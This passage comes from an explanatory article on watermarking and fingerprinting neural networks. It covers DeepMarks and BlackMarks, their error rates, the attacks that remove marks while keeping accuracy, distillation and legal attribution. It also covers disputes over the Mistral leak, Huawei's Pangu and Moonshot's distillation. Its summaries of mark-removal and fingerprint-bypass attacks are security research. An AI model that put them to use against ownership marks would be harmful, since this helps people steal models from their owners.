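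The false-match results are much better documented than those for BlackMarks. The scheme made no false accusations when the permitted rate was set to one in a million. To get enough errors to measure, the team raised that rate to 10% and tested 250 independently trained networks without marks. The scheme wrongly accused somebody for 8.4% of them. When the suspect network was a leaked copy, the scheme named an innocent participant at most 4.2% of the time.

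Participants can evade the scheme by leaking a copy early in training. On CIFAR-10, copies from round 250 of 1,500 were already 86.5% accurate, compared with 87.6% at the end. When two participants merged copies from that round, the final triggers never identified them, and triggers saved from the same round missed them 63% of the time. A company that sells only finished networks would avoid this problem, but it would have to make and mark a separate copy for every customer, as with DeepMarks.

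## What the marks can prove about a stolen model

Owners may hope that marking a model will prevent theft as well as detect it, since customers who know that a leak can be traced have a reason not to leak. Lukas and colleagues write that preventing model theft is difficult but that detecting it is a "powerful deterrent". Neither they nor Koushanfar's group gives evidence about how thieves behave.

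For marks to deter theft, five things have to be true:

1. The mark survives whatever the thief does to the model. Chen and colleagues claim that nobody can remove a DeepMarks fingerprint without making the model worse.
2. The owner can check the suspect model. DeepMarks assumes that the owner can see the weights, and BlackMarks that the owner can send queries.
3. A match is not a coincidence. In *BlackMarks*, a bit error rate of zero counts as proof of authorship.
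4. The match points to the right party. Chen and colleagues promise that the owner can "determine which person has misused the model".
5. A penalty follows. Chen and colleagues treat a network as its builder's intellectual property, but don't discuss what an owner could do after finding a match.

A would-be thief who weighs the odds will be deterred only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds what the model is worth to them.

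### Removing the marks

In a 2021 study that appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy the following year, Lukas and colleagues tested whether marks survive attacks. They attacked eleven marking schemes, including DeepMarks and BlackMarks, on networks trained for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some attacks altered the inputs before they reached the network, some changed the weights, and others trained a new network on the original's outputs. An attack succeeded if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold and lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points. The attacker knew which scheme the owner had used, but not the owner's settings.

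None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the marks while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was three points for the toughest scheme and at most two for the others. No single attack removed all the marks on ImageNet, but a combination of two attacks removed all eleven on both data sets.

DeepMarks did comparatively well. It reduced the marked network's accuracy less than any other scheme, and on CIFAR-10 it was one of three schemes that no other scheme beat on both the strength of the surviving mark and the accuracy the thief lost. But on both data sets it failed against attacks that trained a new network and against weight shifting, an attack the team designed for marks stored in weights.

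An attacker could remove BlackMarks from a CIFAR-10 network in negligible time. On ImageNet, the mark survived transfer learning, in which the attacker starts from a network already trained for another task, but not adversarial training. Its high detection threshold makes removal easier, because an attacker needs to corrupt only about 20% of the bits on ImageNet, compared with about 42% for Uchida's scheme.

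The study may make DeepMarks look stronger than it is, because it tested whether a mark was present, not whether the owner could still identify the customer. On CIFAR-10, a correlation of about 0.4 with the owner's signature was enough to pass. If an attack halved every score, the network would still pass that test, but an owner using the DeepMarks cutoff of 0.85 would read only zeros and could not identify the customer.

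The study favoured the thief in other ways. Attackers who trained a new network could use the whole training set, although without its correct labels. On ImageNet they needed at least 500,000 images, but the computing was cheap. Lukas and colleagues estimated that training an ImageNet network from scratch cost $43 and that removing a mark by transfer learning cost about $10. Those prices are for image classifiers of 2021, and training a large language model costs far more.

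Newer schemes for language models have the same problem. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Anshul Nasery and colleagues bypassed ten recently proposed schemes while keeping the models useful. They assumed that the thief runs the stolen model and controls what it returns, as the operator of a paid service would.

### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers, defeats a mark in the weights because the answers don't contain the weights.

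A DeepMarks fingerprint gets into the weights only through a term the owner adds to the training loss. Someone who trains a new network on the marked network's outputs doesn't use that term, so nothing pushes the new weights towards the fingerprint, and the scores should be noise.

If the new network has a different design, the owner may not be able to calculate the scores. The secret matrix X has one column for each averaged weight in the marked layer, so it doesn't fit a layer of a different size. Lukas and colleagues give this as one reason none of the weight-based schemes they tested survived transfer learning.

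A mark in the answers is more likely to carry over, but the thief is unlikely to send the owner's secret queries while collecting training data. Without those queries, the new network has no examples of the marked answers to learn from, and can reproduce them only if it happens to generalise in the same way.

### Getting access to the suspect model

DeepMarks suits a model file that somebody has leaked online. If the suspect keeps the weights private, the owner has to rely on the suspect to send the averaged weights of the marked layer.

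A guilty suspect can refuse to hand over the layer's averaged weights, or send those of another network. The owner can't detect the substitution, because one layer's averaged weights can't be run as a model and compared with the suspect's service. It would be better to give the complete model file to an independent examiner, who could run it on test inputs and confirm that its answers match the live service's before looking for the fingerprint. The suspect probably wouldn't agree to this without a court order, and the owner would need other grounds for suspicion to get one.

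The examiner would also need the owner's secrets. If these leaked during the case, the suspect or anyone else who learned them could target the marked layer directly. That would make it easier to remove the marks from every other customer's copy.

BlackMarks avoids this problem if the owner can query the suspect's service. But a company that uses a stolen model internally, for example to sort its own medical scans, offers no service to query. Even a public service can change models between the owner's check and the court expert's, so the owner would need a reliable record of the answers from the first check.

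### From a match to a culprit

A court would want to know how often the owner's test is wrong. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors federal judges should weigh before admitting scientific evidence. Other factors include whether anyone has tested the method and whether relevant experts accept it.

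The original papers report little about error rates. BlackMarks tested its keys on six unmarked networks for each of three tasks, half with the same design as the marked network and half with other designs. None matched a key completely. Even if those 18 networks were a fair sample of what rivals might build, the true false-match rate could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. DeepMarks does not report a false-match rate for unrelated networks.

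If a thief adds a second BlackMarks signature to a stolen network, the owner's signature survives, but the thief can now produce a match too. A match alone therefore doesn't show whose signature came first. The owner could settle this with an earlier version of the network that carries only the owner's signature, if there is trustworthy evidence of its date.

A dishonest claimant might not even need to alter the network. In DeepMarks, X has many more entries than the code word has bits, so the claimant could choose an X afterwards that makes somebody else's weights appear to carry almost any code word. An owner can show that the secrets were not chosen afterwards by depositing a sealed record of them with a third party before releasing the model. Adi's team built a similar safeguard into its backdoor mark using a cryptographic commitment, which fixes a value without revealing it. DeepMarks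 and BlackMarks do not include such a safeguard.

DeepMarks identifies a copy, and the owner's records show which customer received it, but neither shows who leaked it. An employee may have posted the file against the customer's orders, or a hacker may have taken it from the customer's servers. The leak could also have come from the owner's side. The owner makes every marked copy, so an accused customer could point out that the owner's staff had access to the same file.

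A licence could avoid part of this problem by making customers responsible for keeping their copies secure. The owner might then have a claim against a customer who was careless with a copy, even without finding the individual who leaked it. A stranger who downloads the leaked file has signed no licence, so the owner would need another legal basis for a claim against them. If a thief is in a country whose courts won't act on the owner's complaint, the thief may face no penalty even if the mark matches perfectly.

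### Leaks and disputes since 2024

In late January 2024, the user "Miqu Dev" posted a language model on the sharing site Hugging Face. People suspected that it came from the French company Mistral, whose prompt format it shared. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on 31 January in a post quoted by Dataconomy. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a watermarked and quantised version of an old model. Quantising stores the weights with less precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.

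The watermark may not have identified the leaker. Mensch did not say that it had, or that each customer's copy had a different mark. Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so access records or a few phone calls might have been enough. There is also no public sign of a penalty. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" and did not demand the file's removal. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported no apparent plan to have it taken down. The leak is no evidence that watermarks deter leaks, and only weak evidence that they don't, because the employee may not have known about the watermark.

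In a dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE model, the accuser relied on traits the models already had rather than on an added mark. On 4 July 2025, somebody using the name HonestAGI published an analysis alleging that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Zhang (2025) reported that HonestAGI found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' attention parameters, the weights that control how a language model relates words to one another. HonestAGI also pointed to a Qwen copyright notice left in Huawei's published code.

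Huawei's research lab replied the next day that it had developed and trained the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder noted that the analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though an archived copy remained. Neither the correlation nor the copyright notice settles whether Huawei copied Qwen. A high correlation is convincing only if independently trained models rarely reach it, and the notice shows that Huawei reused some code, which it could have done while training its own weights. A secret mark in Qwen with a measured false-match rate would have given Alibaba a clearer test.

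The origin of Composer 2, a coding model that the software company Cursor released in March 2026, was easier to establish. Cursor had not disclosed that it built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but confirmed it after users spotted references to Kimi, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model.

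But Cursor had not stolen anything. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. A watermark could have confirmed where Composer 2 came from, but not whether Cursor had permission, which only the contract could show.

By then, the largest disputes were about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models, through more than 16 million exchanges and more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 and had switched between access methods to avoid detection. Days earlier, the Treasury secretary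 had said sanctions were possible if proof emerged, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026).

Anthropic's figures are counts of accounts and exchanges, which a company can compile from its own records without inspecting the suspect's model. Such records can show that somebody collected answers, but not how much those answers contributed to a particular model. A DeepMarks fingerprint in Fable's weights would not help measure that contribution, because distillation doesn't copy the fingerprint.

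In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. It named six of them, including Moonshot, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Being named is some penalty, but commentators at Lawfare doubted that an earlier US plan to fight distillation would frighten Chinese labs. In these cases, the owners believe they know who took their models' abilities but still have trouble holding anyone accountable.

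### Later schemes from Koushanfar's group

Koushanfar's group has since worked on several of these weaknesses separately. *EmMark* (2024) puts an owner's signature in quantised language models. The Mistral model leaked in quantised form, and Chen and colleagues had not tested DeepMarks against quantisation. The owner still needs the suspect model's weights to read an EmMark signature.

*REMARK-LLM* (2024) hides a string of bits in the text that a language model generates. The owner can look for these bits in published text without access to the model that produced it. A match helps show where the text came from, but it doesn't show that anyone has stolen the weights.

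*DeepAttest* (2019) returns to the idea of locking hardware. The group puts a device-specific fingerprint in a network's weights, and a protected part of the device checks for it before letting the network run. The check needs no cooperation from a suspect, and it blocks an unauthorised model instead of leaving the owner to find it later. *AttestLLM* (2025) adapts the approach to language models with billions of parameters. Both depend on hardware that enforces the check, so a thief can still copy the weights and run them on an ordinary computer.
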